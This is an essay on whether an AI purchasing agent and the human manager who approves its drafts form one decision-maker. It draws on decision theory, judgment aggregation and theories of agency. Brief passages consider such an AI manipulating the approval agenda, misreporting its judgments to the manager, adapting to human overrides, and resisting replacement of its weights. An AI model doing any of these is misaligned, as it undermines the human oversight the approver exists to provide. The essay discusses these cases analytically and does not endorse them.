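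MUPI is a proposal meant to produce similar behaviour without logical counterfactuals. According to a passage quoted in a comment on *Functional decision theory has open problems within it, but it is correct*, a MUPI agent is uncertain which program it is running. When it considers an act, it updates its beliefs about itself and other agents with a similar structure. This would help an AI coordinate with its own copies. How much it could learn about a human approver would depend on how alike they are, and the approver would still be part of its environment.

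### Good rules and rational acts

Even if the algorithms were clear, FDT might be wrong about what it is rational to do. Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, explains his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). In one of his cases, a person can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, and nothing similar will happen again. A follower of FDT refuses, because people who refuse are unlikely to be blackmailed. Schwarz calls this insane, since the person is already being blackmailed and "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

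The manager is in a similar position once she receives contract X. If no other draft will follow, she loses 4 by refusing X and gains nothing.

MacAskill's own case is more extreme. A person must take one of two boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn her to death, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor, wrong only once in a trillion trillion times, put the bomb in the left box after predicting that she would take the right one. A follower of FDT takes the left box, because the predictor would almost certainly have left the bomb out for someone whose rule was to take that box. MacAskill considers this absurd because the person already knows what each box holds.

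Demski replied that the rule should be judged by the odds before the prediction, on which it saves $100 almost every time. He compared the objection to a gambler's complaint about a good bet that lost. Another commenter argued that UDT can't represent someone who cares about herself but not her copies, because it ranks whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is the chooser. An AI's makers can leave out that kind of selfishness, but the human approver may well have it.

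Soares denies that such choosers give up a sure gain. In the case of the stranded traveller, he says it is a mistake to imagine being in the city without paying, because an accurate driver would have left a non-payer in the desert. He accepts that someone could fairly reject his view of what is possible. The dispute over the manager who can see the steel in her warehouse is entirely about what is possible, so his reply won't persuade a causal theorist to pay the premium.

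Schwarz separates the rational act from the rule an engineer should build into an agent. He allows that purely selfish agents might do better over a lifetime with FDT, but recommends changing what the agent cares about instead. A follower of CDT with enough pride will also refuse to pay a blackmailer. Similarly, the manufacturer could treat a broken promise as a $60,000 loss when it reviews the manager's work. If she cares enough about the review, she will approve the $50,000 premium on causal grounds. A supplier who foresees this and expects the AI to propose the premium will ship the steel.

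The engineer's question applies only to the AI, since nobody builds the manager. Even if FDT were the right design for the AI, it wouldn't follow that the manager should refuse contract X.

In another of Schwarz's cases, a man knows that having children would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT had advised against children, the son would probably not exist, so as a follower of FDT he has children and is miserable. Schwarz uses the case to show that followers of FDT must choose as if they were deciding for everyone who follows it. The same could apply to purchasing. If copies of one AI draft contracts for a thousand manufacturers, each copy that follows FDT must suppose that all the relevant drafts change together. The manager may be the only one who uses her rule, and only in one office. She and the AI would then face different decision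 problems even if they wanted the same contract.

*Reframing LessWrong-Style Decision Theory as Commitment* offers a more promising defence. Nearly everyone agrees that a person should bind herself in advance to refuse blackmail if she can. The essay treats a follower of FDT as someone who has made one general commitment to act as she would have wanted to bind herself. This view recommends the same acts as FDT but needn't call them rational at the moment of choice. It avoids Schwarz's main objection by answering a different question, though it leaves open what to suppose about agents who are similar but not identical.

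It doesn't turn the AI and the manager into one decision-maker, though. Training might commit the AI to proposing every promised premium, but that wouldn't commit the manager to approving any of them.

### Dealing with the pair as a unit

Outsiders often deal with the AI and the manager as if they were one party. The supplier forecasts whether the manufacturer will pay, signs a contract with it and charges it a penalty if the money is late. People who think there are two decision-makers have to explain why treating them as one works.

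Prediction is the easiest part, because a supplier can forecast C accurately without modelling anyone's decision function. The supplier might rely entirely on the manufacturer's payment record, just as people forecast traffic without supposing that a road makes decisions. MacAskill makes a similar point with a predictor who knows only whether the chooser is Scottish or English. On his reading, a follower of FDT would treat such a forecast as mere correlation and take both boxes. Demski shares some of the worry that followers of FDT would take two boxes more often than they should.

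The manufacturer is the party to the contract, and it can replace the AI or the manager without ending the contract. The contract is therefore no evidence that the AI and the manager together form an agent.

Sanctions are harder to explain, because a fine works by giving someone a reason to act differently. In Tong's warehouse, neither the robot nor the operator was at fault, but an insurer could still raise the premiums until the accidents stopped. If a supervisor responded with a new procedure, defenders of the view that there are two decision-makers could credit the change to a third. But if the robot and the operator worked out a warning signal together, they did at least some of the joint deliberation that those defenders assume is missing.

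## The view that only an organised group is an agent

Suppose the warehouse robot and its operator agree on a warning signal for weak brackets. A month later an aisle floods, and they have no signal for that. Philosophers of group agency care most about this later case. Two parties who solve one problem together have acted jointly, but on this view the pair is an agent only if it also has an organisation through which it can form beliefs and goals and act on them when circumstances change.

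### What a group needs in order to be an agent

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit developed the view in their book *Group Agency* (2011), mainly for companies, courts and states. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List 2021) sets out three conditions for being an agent. An agent must have internal states that represent the world, which serve as its beliefs, and others that motivate it, which serve as its goals. It must also be able to act on its surroundings, pursuing its goals in light of its beliefs. None of this requires a brain, so a robot or a company can qualify, just as a person can.

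List thinks that some companies are agents. Economists explain what a firm does by treating it as a rational agent that wants profit. If they can't explain it without that assumption, he argues, they have a provisional reason to believe the firm is an agent, just as physicists have a provisional reason to believe in gravity. The pedestrians on a street don't qualify, because treating them as one agent explains nothing. This test is hard for the purchasing pair to pass. The supplier can explain last year's contracts by what the AI drafted and why the manager signed. As long as that explanation works, she doesn't need to attribute a third set of beliefs to the pair.

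In *Five elements of group agency*, Pettit (2023) stresses that agents are flexible. A simple robot that sets fallen bottles upright is an agent because it adjusts to the size, shape and position of each bottle, whereas a sunflower that turns with the sun is not. People on a beach who form a chain to save a drowning child act together, but nothing about the group settles what it would have done if it had had a life raft or been on a crumbling cliff. A company or a club is different because it has "a plan, as it were, for making plans".

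The written approval procedure didn't cover the supplier's offer of a stake in her company instead of a discount. On Pettit's account, the AI and the manager needed an established way to reach a response, rather than a response prepared in advance. For example, the AI might summarise any new kind of offer, list the commitments it would affect, and wait for the manager to say which goal comes first. This requires much less of them than UDT1.1 does.

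Pettit also expects a group's attitudes to survive changes of personnel. If the pair's opinion of a supplier exists only in the AI's working memory and the manager's head, much of it disappears when the company installs a new model or the manager takes another job. More of it would survive if the next model and the next manager both had to work from a shared record.

It is less clear whether an AI can be a member of such a group. Pettit defines group agency as something that human beings exercise together, and he holds that they must knowingly go along with their parts, willingly or not. He contrasts them with bees, which each follow a more or less fixed program even though the colony pursues goals. An AI may be more like a bee than a human member. But Pettit requires members to go along knowingly because we hold people responsible for what they do and so can't regard their contributions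 as reflexes. That reason doesn't obviously apply to software, so an AI that contributes reliably might count as a member without meeting this requirement.

### Three judges and a contract

An agent's beliefs have to fit together well enough to guide its actions, and a group's beliefs can fail to do so even when each member's beliefs succeed. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) illustrates this with a court of three judges. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it.

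| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

In the discursive dilemma, each judge is consistent, but a majority accepts each of the two premises and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The court must then either contradict itself or overrule the majority on at least one question.

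List and Pettit proved that the trouble isn't peculiar to majority voting. Their theorem concerns groups of two or more people who must judge at least two claims, p and q, along with "p and q" and its negation. They place three conditions on the group's procedure:

- Universal domain: the procedure works for every combination of judgments the members might hold, provided each member is rational.
- Anonymity: the result stays the same if the members swap judgments with each other.
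- Systematicity: the group's verdict on a claim depends only on which members accept that claim, and depends on it in the same way for every claim.

No procedure that meets all three conditions can guarantee group judgments that are complete, consistent and deductively closed. Complete judgments include each claim or its negation, consistent ones never include both, and deductively closed ones include whatever follows from them. The theorem also holds if "p or q" replaces "p and q" (List 2009, *The theory of judgment aggregation*).

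### When the group has two members

The proof for a pair is short. Suppose the AI accepts p and the manager accepts not-p, so each claim has one supporter. Anonymity and systematicity then require the pair to treat the two claims alike. If it accepts both, it is inconsistent, and if it accepts neither, it is incomplete.

Dropping anonymity achieves very little, although the requirement may seem out of place when the AI proposes and the manager approves. If the pair sides with the manager when she and the AI disagree about p, systematicity requires it to side with her on every claim they dispute. If the pair also accepts whatever both of them accept, its judgments are the same as hers. According to List's review, Pauly and van Hees proved that larger groups also end up with a dictator.

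If the pair gives up completeness instead, it can use another rule, accepting a claim only when both members do. This is roughly how approval works. It also keeps the pair consistent, because two consistent members can't both accept a contradiction. But the pair will often have no opinion. List and Pettit warn that a group that can decide only when its members largely agree would usually get nothing done.

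Suppose the AI and the manager fill in a form about the winter's steel supply. The AI has read messages from the supplier's mill and expects a strike there (p) but no ice in the port (not q). The manager has talked to the harbour master and expects ice (q) but no strike (not p). Both therefore accept that a strike or ice will interrupt deliveries (p or q).

| | Strike (p) | Ice (q) | Strike or ice (p or q) |
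|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Yes | No | Yes |
| Manager | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pair, if only shared claims count | Open | Open | Yes |
| Pair, if unapproved claims count as denied | No | No | Yes |

If only shared claims count, the record is incomplete but still useful. A company that knows only that something will go wrong can order some steel from another mill and book some rail freight. If unapproved claims count as denied, the company warns its customers of an interruption but prepares for neither of its two possible causes. No probability function fits these beliefs, because the probability of "p or q" can't exceed the sum of the probabilities of p and q. The FDT formula requires a probability distribution P, which a composite with this record doesn't have.

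Under an approval system, a company can easily end up treating an undecided claim as false. If either party doesn't sign for the rail freight, nobody books it, and the company then acts as if it were sure the port would stay open.

The wording of the form also matters. Suppose it had asked whether the mill will keep working and whether the port will stay open. Neither claim would have had two supporters, so the form would have recorded the pair as expecting both a strike and ice. That is consistent and rather prudent, but only by luck. If the manager had expected neither a strike nor ice, the same form would have recorded a strike but no interruption.

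### Repairing the record

One repair is for the AI and the manager to approve only the premises and derive the rest from them. If unapproved premises count as denied, the pair denies the strike, denies the ice and concludes that nothing will interrupt deliveries. The pair's views are then consistent, but both members believe the conclusion is false. List and Pettit describe a similar case in which three employees all reject giving up a pay rise to fund a safety measure, although a majority accepts each of the three premises in its favour. If unapproved premises are instead left undecided, the conclusion is undecided too, and the pair can no longer assert the one claim its members agreed on.

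The pair could also decide the claims one at a time, with earlier answers constraining later ones. Suppose it first accepts "strike or ice". If the strike is next on the form, the pair denies it and must then accept ice, which is the manager's view. If ice is next, the pair denies it and must then accept the strike, which is the AI's view. An AI that writes the form could therefore get its way by placing the claim it wants denied before the other. List notes that whoever sets the agenda can manipulate rules of this kind.

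Members can also manipulate the outcome by misreporting their judgments. If the court bases its verdict on the judges' votes on the premises, Judge 2, who sees a breach but no valid contract, can prevent a finding of liability by pretending to see no breach either. List reports that a procedure is immune to such tactics only if the group's verdict on each claim depends solely on the members' judgments of that claim, which is also the feature that leads to contradiction. An AI whose goals differ from the manager's would have a reason to misreport its judgments in this way.

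Another family of rules picks the consistent record closest to what the members believe. One way to measure closeness is to count how many of a record's answers to the three claims on the form each member disagrees with, then add the counts. Adopting the AI's answers gives a total of two disagreements, both the manager's, and adopting the manager's answers gives two from the AI. Recording both a strike and ice also gives two, one from each member. Recording no strike, no ice and no interruption gives four. The rule therefore excludes this last record, which approval of the premises produced, but leaves the other three tied.

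Pettit suggests a straw vote with feedback. The members vote on each claim and check the result against their earlier votes. If they find a contradiction, they identify the smallest set of votes that causes it and discuss which to give up. A program could do the checking. The discussion is harder, because the manager must give her reasons, not just a yes or no, and the AI must reopen questions she has already answered. The manager might then read the messages from the mill, and the AI might consider the harbour master's forecast. Pettit admits that the members may fail to agree, in which case they fail as a group.

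The company could also let the manager decide whenever a contradiction appears. List and Pettit consider such authority realistic if it is limited, and many approvers would presumably expect it. But if her authority is unlimited, the case for seeing a group here weakens. Pettit observes that a body that simply follows one spokesperson might be better described as that person, with others helping to carry out her wishes.

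The best evidence for a separate agent would come from a compromise. Suppose that after their discussion the AI still doubts the ice and the manager still doubts the strike, but they agree to assume that both will happen. The company then pays for both rail freight and steel from another mill. Neither member's beliefs alone would have led it to pay for both, and the assumption will also affect later decisions about stock and prices. Pettit says that a group forms "a mind of its own" in this way.

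He adds that such a group can make commitments. When the manufacturer announces through an agreed procedure that it will pay the $50,000 premium, it can't later plead that it misread its own intentions, because the announcement created the intention. The value of a good reputation can then give it a reason to keep that intention. If the supplier believed the commitment, it would ship the steel. Because the commitment relies on ordinary incentives, a composite that followed CDT could make it just as well as one that followed FDT.

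### Asking what "we" should do

Economists have proposed a different test for joint agency, based on how the members reason instead of how consistent they are. Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach separately developed the theory of team reasoning, partly to explain games like the two-button game, which game theorists call Hi-Lo. Gold's *Team Reasoning* explains that standard game theory can justify pressing 2 only if a player already expects the other to press 2. A team reasoner instead asks what "we" want to achieve and what her part in it is. She compares the joint policies, sees that (2,2) is best and presses 2.

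Team reasoning answers the complaint that nobody deliberates about C. If the AI and the manager both reason as a team, each compares the possible joint outputs, even though each can carry out only one part. They don't need to run the same algorithm, a requirement that made it difficult to treat them like the prisoner and her twin. However, they must know that both of them see the problem as shared, and they must agree on which joint policy is best.

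In *Collective Intentions and Team Agency*, Gold and Sugden (2007) use the theory to distinguish joint action from mere mutual adjustment. In their Hawk-Dove game, two people want the same resource. If both offer to share, each gets 2. If one demands everything and the other gives way, the one who demands gets 3 and the other gets 0. If both demand everything, they fight and each loses 5. Suppose everyone knows that people in the first player's position demand and people in the second player's position give way. Each player then acts sensibly given what the other will do, and several well-known accounts of collective intention would count the result as something the two intend together. Gold and Sugden disagree, because neither player has asked "What should we do?"

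An AI and the manager who approves its work could settle into the same pattern. The AI drafts contracts that suit its own goals because the manager always signs, and she signs because objecting takes an afternoon. They wouldn't be a team, even though their joint output would be stable and easy to predict.

An AI agent looks able to do its part in forming such a group with its human approver. In *Theories of team agency* (2007), Gold and Sugden write team reasoning out as explicit rules that lead from premises about the situation and the team's goal to a conclusion about what to do. A program can follow rules like these, and the robot that found the best joint strategy for building Tetris shapes did something close to it. Gold also reports Elisabeth Pacherie's argument that Bacharach's version of team reasoning demands less of the reasoner than rival accounts do, and so can explain how young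 children cooperate.

Bacharach and Sugden disagree about what makes an individual a member of a team. Bacharach describes a psychological process in which features of the situation lead someone to think of a group as "us". That person then works for the group's goal even if some of the others don't. Sugden treats team reasoning as a choice, and holds that a person who makes it still needs some assurance that the others have made it too. An AI built on Bacharach's model would serve the pair's goal whether or not the manager did, while one built on Sugden's would do so only once it had reason to expect that she would too.

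Team reasoning is harder to apply to the manager. She can ask what "we" should do about the strike and the ice, and her part in the best joint policy may well be to refuse bad drafts. But her company also has her check the AI's work in case its goals differ from hers, and if they do, the team may have no single objective to pursue. By Sugden's standard, she can't reason as a team member until she has some confidence in the AI, and the company has her check its work partly because it lacks that confidence.

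A team also needs a goal. Bacharach requires at least that the team prefers any outcome that is better for one member and worse for none. This settles the button game but not the choice between contract X, worth 10 to the AI and 4 to the manager, and contract Y, worth 6 and 8. He suggests that people may fall back on principles of fairness, such as those in John Nash's theory of bargaining. Nash's rule multiplies the members' gains, which gives 40 for X and 48 for Y, so a team that had to pick one of the two would pick Y. Sugden prefers to think of team reasoning as cooperation for mutual advantage. Both members gain from either contract, so mutual advantage alone doesn't determine which one the team should pick.

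The philosopher Susan Hurley went further than either of them. In *The limits of individualism are not the limits of rationality* (2003), she denies that the individual is the only unit of rational agency, and adds in a note that Newcomb's problem can also be interpreted as a case of collective action. She thinks a person should act as part of whichever unit best achieves her goals. Gold objects that this assumes a standpoint from which to compare units, and that if the goals are the individual's, it is unclear why they should take priority over the group's. Bacharach and Sugden avoid the difficulty by denying that anyone can choose team reasoning on instrumental grounds. An employer, though, has its own goals and can judge whether a manager serves them better by thinking of the AI as a colleague or as a source of drafts.

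### Groups with human and AI members

List suggests that a group agent is a special kind of AI whose hardware is social instead of electronic. Both take in information from several sources and revise their beliefs, and both have to be rational as a whole. But what a group's members think and do within its structure determines what the group believes, whereas an AI's designers only influence what it believes. The purchasing pair depends on the AI and the manager as a group depends on its members, so the results on judgment aggregation apply to the pair. List sets aside hybrid systems such as remotely piloted drones, but his three conditions don't exclude them.

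Philosophers have taken up mixed groups of humans and AI more directly since 2024. The programme of a workshop in Oxford, the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* (2025), included the question of whether AI systems could be members of group agents. Its contact person, David Storrs-Fox, had already argued that they could. In *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible* (2024), he imagines a future Boeing in which AI agents work as engineers, managers and inspectors. He thinks such a company could still grasp moral matters through its human members, but would be culpable for a particular act only if humans played an appropriate part in bringing it about.

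Someone might object that the human members already form a group agent without the AI. Storrs-Fox answers that the left-handed employees of a company usually don't form an agent, since they have no goals or coordination apart from the whole company. Replacing all their right-handed colleagues with AI wouldn't change that. The argument is persuasive for a large company but weak for a manager paired with one AI. The manager is still an agent with her own goals without the AI, so anyone who wants to treat the pair as an additional agent needs another reason.

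*Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* (2025) argues that a human and a machine form a collective agent if their goals are aligned, their abilities complement each other and their interaction is stable. They don't need to share any conscious experience. A doctor who understands a patient's circumstances and an AI that finds patterns in thousands of scans might qualify. One objection is that these criteria would make every useful tool part of an agent. The paper replies by distinguishing contributions that help to constitute the joint thinking from those that merely assist it.

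The winter form suggests that the three criteria are too weak. The AI and the manager both want a reliable supply of steel, each knows something the other doesn't, and they may have worked together smoothly for years. Yet they can still record that a strike or ice is coming, that there will be no strike, and that there will be no ice. Like List and Pettit, the paper expects a collective agent's beliefs to be consistent, but the three criteria include no procedure for making them consistent. Aligned goals are also the hardest of the three to establish, and the paper defends them only as a theoretical possibility.

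Part of the disagreement is about what "agent" means. IVADO (2026), a Canadian AI research consortium, observes that AI researchers often call a system an agent without implying that it has experiences or moral responsibility, while philosophers usually mean a member of a moral and political community. List's three conditions are closer to the researchers' usage, and he treats moral agency as requiring more. A well-organised purchasing pair could therefore be an agent in his sense without being a fit target for blame.

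One could also see a single agent here without seeing a group. Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, ask how AI used as a "cognitive extender" affects its user's standing as a moral agent. If the purchasing AI extends the manager's thinking, as a notebook extends someone's memory, then the manager is the only agent and the decision theory is hers. This view fits an arrangement in which she can rewrite any draft, but it fits the winter form badly, because there a claim goes on the record only if the AI accepts it as well.

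## The view that the boundary of the agent is chosen

So far the AI and the manager have looked like one agent, two agents, a group, and a manager with a very capable notebook. Each description suited some way of organising the work or some reason for asking. The fourth position holds that no deeper fact makes one description correct and the others mistaken. One version of it is for observers, who describe an existing system, and another is for builders, who can still decide how the system's parts fit together.

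### The intentional stance

The observer's version comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. His *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) presents the stance as a strategy for prediction. An observer attributes beliefs and desires to a system and predicts that it will do whatever would be rational for an agent that had them. If this works, the system is an intentional system, "whatever its innards".

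The online essay *Grokking the Intentional Stance* quotes Dennett's instructions for predicting what a thing will do. The observer first decides to treat it as a rational agent. She then works out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, and what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs and desires. The steel supplier can do this with the purchasing pair. The pair ought to know that its warehouse is nearly empty and ought to want the factory to keep running, so it will probably accept a higher price this week. The supplier doesn't need to know whether the AI or the manager checked the warehouse.

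List also starts from the usefulness of treating a firm as an agent, but he takes this as evidence that the firm really is one. Dennett, by contrast, says that we decide on pragmatic grounds whether something is an intentional system, without asking whether it really has beliefs (quoted in Stephen Stich, *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, 2011).

That criterion also admits thermostats, which we can describe as wanting the room to be at 65 degrees. Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposes a "unity condition". An animal may seek food in many ways, each with a different sensory trigger. A physiological account is unlikely to show what these behaviours have in common, but saying that the animal wants food does. The purchasing pair might meet this condition if it bought from another mill in March, paid early in April and accepted a lower grade of steel in May, each time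 through a different mixture of drafts and corrections. "They want to keep the factory supplied" would then show what these varied decisions have in common. The phrase adds little if the AI always drafts the cheapest offer and the manager always signs.

*Agency in Physics* (2020) reaches a similar view from thermodynamics. A person can compress a gas by pushing a piston, but wind can also compress air by driving it down a mountain. We call the person an agent when our account leaves out the physical causes of the push. By this reasoning, the supplier makes the AI and the manager one agent by ignoring everything that passes between them.

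Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) make the most general case for this view in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They take an agent to be something that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that each of these properties depends on a prior choice, and they call the four choices a reference frame. A stick in someone's hand may belong to the person or to the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has a goal if we count doing that as a goal. A fixed rule is adaptive if any change in its output counts as adapting, but not if adapting requires its answer to the same input to change. The argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal definition of frames and a proof to later work.

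### Where builders draw the line

Builders can create an agent's boundary rather than having to find it. In *Designing Preferences, Beliefs, and Identities for Artificial Intelligence*, Conitzer (2019) calls this "identity design". He considers self-driving cars that all receive the same software updates, based partly on one another's data, which makes it awkward to say that each car contains a separate AI. But an owner may expect the AI in her car to put her safety first and keep her location private, and she may not buy the car otherwise. That gives the maker a reason to treat each car as a separate agent.

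A designer can also draw the agent's boundary in different places for different functions. Conitzer's cars might favour their own passengers but share all their data, or act for everyone's benefit but share very little. A designer can also choose what software forgets, whereas making people forget specific things is impossible or wrong. Conitzer suggests that if a system's memory is wiped each time it starts work for a new user, we may want to count it as several agents.

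A company that sells purchasing AI would face these choices. It might pool steel prices from all its customers, give each AI and its manager a shared memory of their own negotiations, and have the AI pursue the goals of the manufacturer it works for. The unit would then be all the customers for data, the AI and its manager for memory, and the manufacturer for goals. If the company also served the steel supplier, it would have to keep the two sides' memories separate, or the AI would know both sides' limits.

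Legal systems can also choose where to draw an agent's boundary. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies confer to solve practical problems and can split up as needed. A society could, for example, create an individual that AI contracts can bind, without first deciding whether the AI is conscious.

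Identity design can shape only part of a composite. The builders can set the AI's goals, its memory and what it shows the manager, but they can't redesign the manager.

### A causal test and three approvers

Usefulness is a loose standard, but an experiment can make it stricter. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) count a system as an agent if it would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly is not an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

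Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can head left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it intended only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 90%, so heading right wins the cheese 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70% of the time. If the cheese is usually on the left instead, and the mouse knows this, it heads left. If the ice gets so bad that the mouse usually slides the wrong way, it also heads left, to end up on the right.

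To test a larger system, an analyst lists its variables and changes how one of them works, making sure that whoever might respond knows about the change. She holds the rest fixed and checks whether any decision rule changes. If one does, she repeats the test with the act it governs cut off from its effects. If the rule no longer responds, it was responding because of those effects, and the act counts as a decision. A similar cut separates goals from means. The mouse stops adapting to the ice once its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, so the cheese is the goal. The analyst assigns decisions that share a goal to the same agent.

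Kenton and colleagues don't apply the test to a pair like ours, but it carries over. Let the variables be the AI's draft, the manager's response, and a payoff for each of them. The change is that courts stop enforcing penalties for late delivery, so a penalty clause no longer brings the steel on time. The AI learns of this and starts asking suppliers for a deposit instead. (An AI that kept drafting penalties until its makers retrained it would fail the test alone and pass only together with its training process. Kenton and colleagues think this is true of most systems trained by trial and error.)

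A manager who always says yes signs the AI's new drafts just as she signed the old ones. Her rule hasn't changed, so by this test there is only one agent, the AI, and her signature is part of how it acts.

The manager with a fixed checklist signs any draft below $720 a tonne that includes a penalty for late delivery. Her answers depend on the draft, but her checklist stays the same after the penalty has become worthless. By the test, the AI is again the only agent, and it now has a reason to keep the useless clause because she will refuse a draft without it. Kenton and colleagues give a similar analysis of an AI whose actions a human may override. They represent the override as a chance event, and the AI adapts to how it works.

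This count depends on how long the analyst waits. If the company revises the checklist every January and drops the penalty, the manager's signatures eventually follow the consequences. The checklist and the people who revise it then make up a second agent. Kenton and colleagues make the same point about a thermostat. It wouldn't adapt to a heater that cooled the room, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would do that.

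The manager who reconsiders hears about the courts, stops insisting on penalties and asks for a deposit. Under the test, she and the AI count as two agents if they have separate payoffs and as one if they share a payoff. Kenton and colleagues got the one-agent result when they analysed the game in which a human and a robot have the same reward, and they call it incorrect. Their procedure sorts decisions by goal, so it can't separate two agents with the same goal. Someone who believes that the composite is one decision-maker could accept the result.

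They suggest that a condition about memory might fix the problem. Roughly, the decision rules of a single agent should not depend on each other in a circle. The AI's best draft depends on how the manager will respond, and if the draft is her only clue to messages she hasn't read, her best response depends on how the AI drafts. The two would then count as separate agents. If she reads all the messages herself, she no longer needs to know the AI's habits, and the circle disappears. On this criterion, a company could turn two agents with a shared payoff into one by giving the manager access to the AI's inbox.

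The number of agents also depends on the choice of variables. An analyst who models only the final contract, and leaves out the draft and the response, will find one agent even when the manager reconsiders and has a payoff of her own. The analyst can't avoid the choice by including all three, because Kenton and colleagues require variables to be logically independent and a signed draft is the contract. They describe a learning system in which one component picks actions and another scores them. It contains two agents in a detailed model and one in a coarser model, and they regard both models as accurate. In the online discussion of *Discovering Agents*, a co-author expects that simplifying a model will usually preserve whether there is any agent, but not how many there are. A critic there objects that the method also needs someone to decide what counts as a policy, and doubts that this decision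 has a right answer.

### What counts as the AI

All this treats the AI as a single unit, which is also open to question. *The Artificial Self*, a 2026 essay on how AI systems conceive of themselves, lists several things "the AI" might refer to: the trained weights, a persona, one conversation, the model together with its tools and memory, a succession of models, or every copy now running.

The choice of boundary can affect an AI's behaviour. An AI that identifies with its weights might resist their replacement, whereas one that identifies with a line of models might see replacement as normal. The essay reports that telling an AI to adopt a different identity can change its actions as much as giving it different goals. In a purchasing department, an AI that identifies with one negotiation might want to close the deal before the conversation ends, while one that identifies with the company's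 whole purchasing system, including the manager, might hand over an unfinished draft.

Product design also matters. A user who can rewind a conversation can learn from each refusal and try again on a version of the AI that doesn't remember refusing. According to the essay, this gives an AI reason to reveal less and to rely on fixed policies instead of arguing each case. A manager who can regenerate a draft until she likes it has the same advantage over her AI.

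Asking an AI where it thinks it ends may not settle the agent's boundary, because its answer may reflect its instructions more than its structure. *The Artificial Self* reports that models generally prefer coherent identities, but a follow-up, *Incoherent AI identities can also be stable*, found that they may also keep an incoherent identity given in their instructions when offered a coherent one. This tendency was weaker in more capable models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.

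Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, doubt that agents built on language models have a boundary. They describe such an agent as an assemblage of weights, coordinating code, memory, prompts, tools and current context. An operator can swap any of these without changing the agent's name, and one name may conceal a team of models. They conclude that reputation can't work for such agents, because a good record belongs to the name and not to whatever now acts under it.

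This is a problem for a supplier who expects the manufacturer to pay its $50,000 premium because it always has. The human approver can help, since she has a lasting identity and something to lose. But she makes the pair more predictable only if she affects what it does. If she signs everything, the pair's output changes whenever the model is replaced.

### Whether the advice is free too

If anyone may move the boundary, it seems anyone may also change what a decision theory recommends. In the button game, suppose the AI is 90% sure that the manager will press 1. As an agent on its own, it should press 1, which is worth $90 on average, compared with $20 for pressing 2. As half of an agent that includes her, it should press 2, because the best joint policy is worth $200. When two of Conitzer's cars meet, each does better by driving aggressively whatever the other does, but both would do better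 if both drove defensively, so the right choice again depends on whether the agent is one car or the pair. Abel and colleagues cite a formal result that a learning system's optimal policy can depend on where we draw its boundary.

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) raises the more general objection that if agency depends on the observer's frame, it is a property of a perspective rather than an objective feature of the system. The paper instead looks for a kind of information processing that all agents must have.

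Defenders can reply that answers which depend on a frame aren't therefore arbitrary. Once an analyst has fixed her variables and time span, it is a fact that the manager with the checklist doesn't adapt. A purpose also rules out most frames. Abel and colleagues suggest that Dennett's idea of usefulness could become a formal rule for choosing frames by how well they predict or explain. A supplier who picks a bad frame will lose money. Other purposes limit the choice in other ways. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026), which asks which AI systems might deserve moral concern, allows that two systems could have the same functional self and still be separate candidates for that concern. A researcher counting possible victims therefore can't count two systems as one just because they run the same function, although a follower of FDT might treat them as one when choosing how to act.

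The purpose of advice is to help someone choose, so the boundary should enclose what that person can settle. Whoever writes the approval procedure can settle both buttons and should specify 2 for each. An AI that can't reach the manager can settle only its own button and should press 1. These recommendations don't conflict, because they are for choosers who can settle different things.

This is a good answer to the charge that anything goes, but it relies on a notion of what a chooser can settle, and the decision theories disagree about that. A follower of CDT counts only what her act causes. A follower of FDT also counts whatever depends on the same function, so she may place the second car inside the boundary. Two advisers with the same purpose could therefore draw the boundary in different places. To agree on it, they would first have to agree on what else would have been different if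 the AI, the manager or the pair had chosen differently.

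## What it means to suppose that the joint output had been different

To work out what else would have been different, we have to suppose that the chooser acted differently, but a computer program usually could not have done so. *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*, an online critique of the idea, describes a robot that learns its own source code, believes it is free to take action X or action Y, and takes X. Later it runs the code on what it had observed at the time, and the code returns X. The code could no more have returned Y than 6288 + 1048 could have equaled 7337, so it is hard to say what "if I had taken Y" means.

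### One program with one output

FDT needs such suppositions, which philosophers call counterpossibles. Yudkowsky and Soares wanted an operator for supposing any logical sentence true and updating everything else to match. They don't know how to define one, so their formula takes a finished graph as given. They regard the gap as technical rather than philosophical, because mathematicians can reason about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. The comparison suits a chooser who hasn't yet worked out her own output better than it suits the robot, which has finished the calculation.

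CDT, too, requires an agent to suppose things that can't happen. In *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent*, an exchange with an unnamed reader published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Soares points out that a deterministic program compares several actions but will take only one, so it has to reason about impossible outcomes. A follower of CDT who faces her twin imagines defecting while the twin cooperates, which can't happen if they are identical. For Soares, the theories differ in which impossibilities an agent should imagine.

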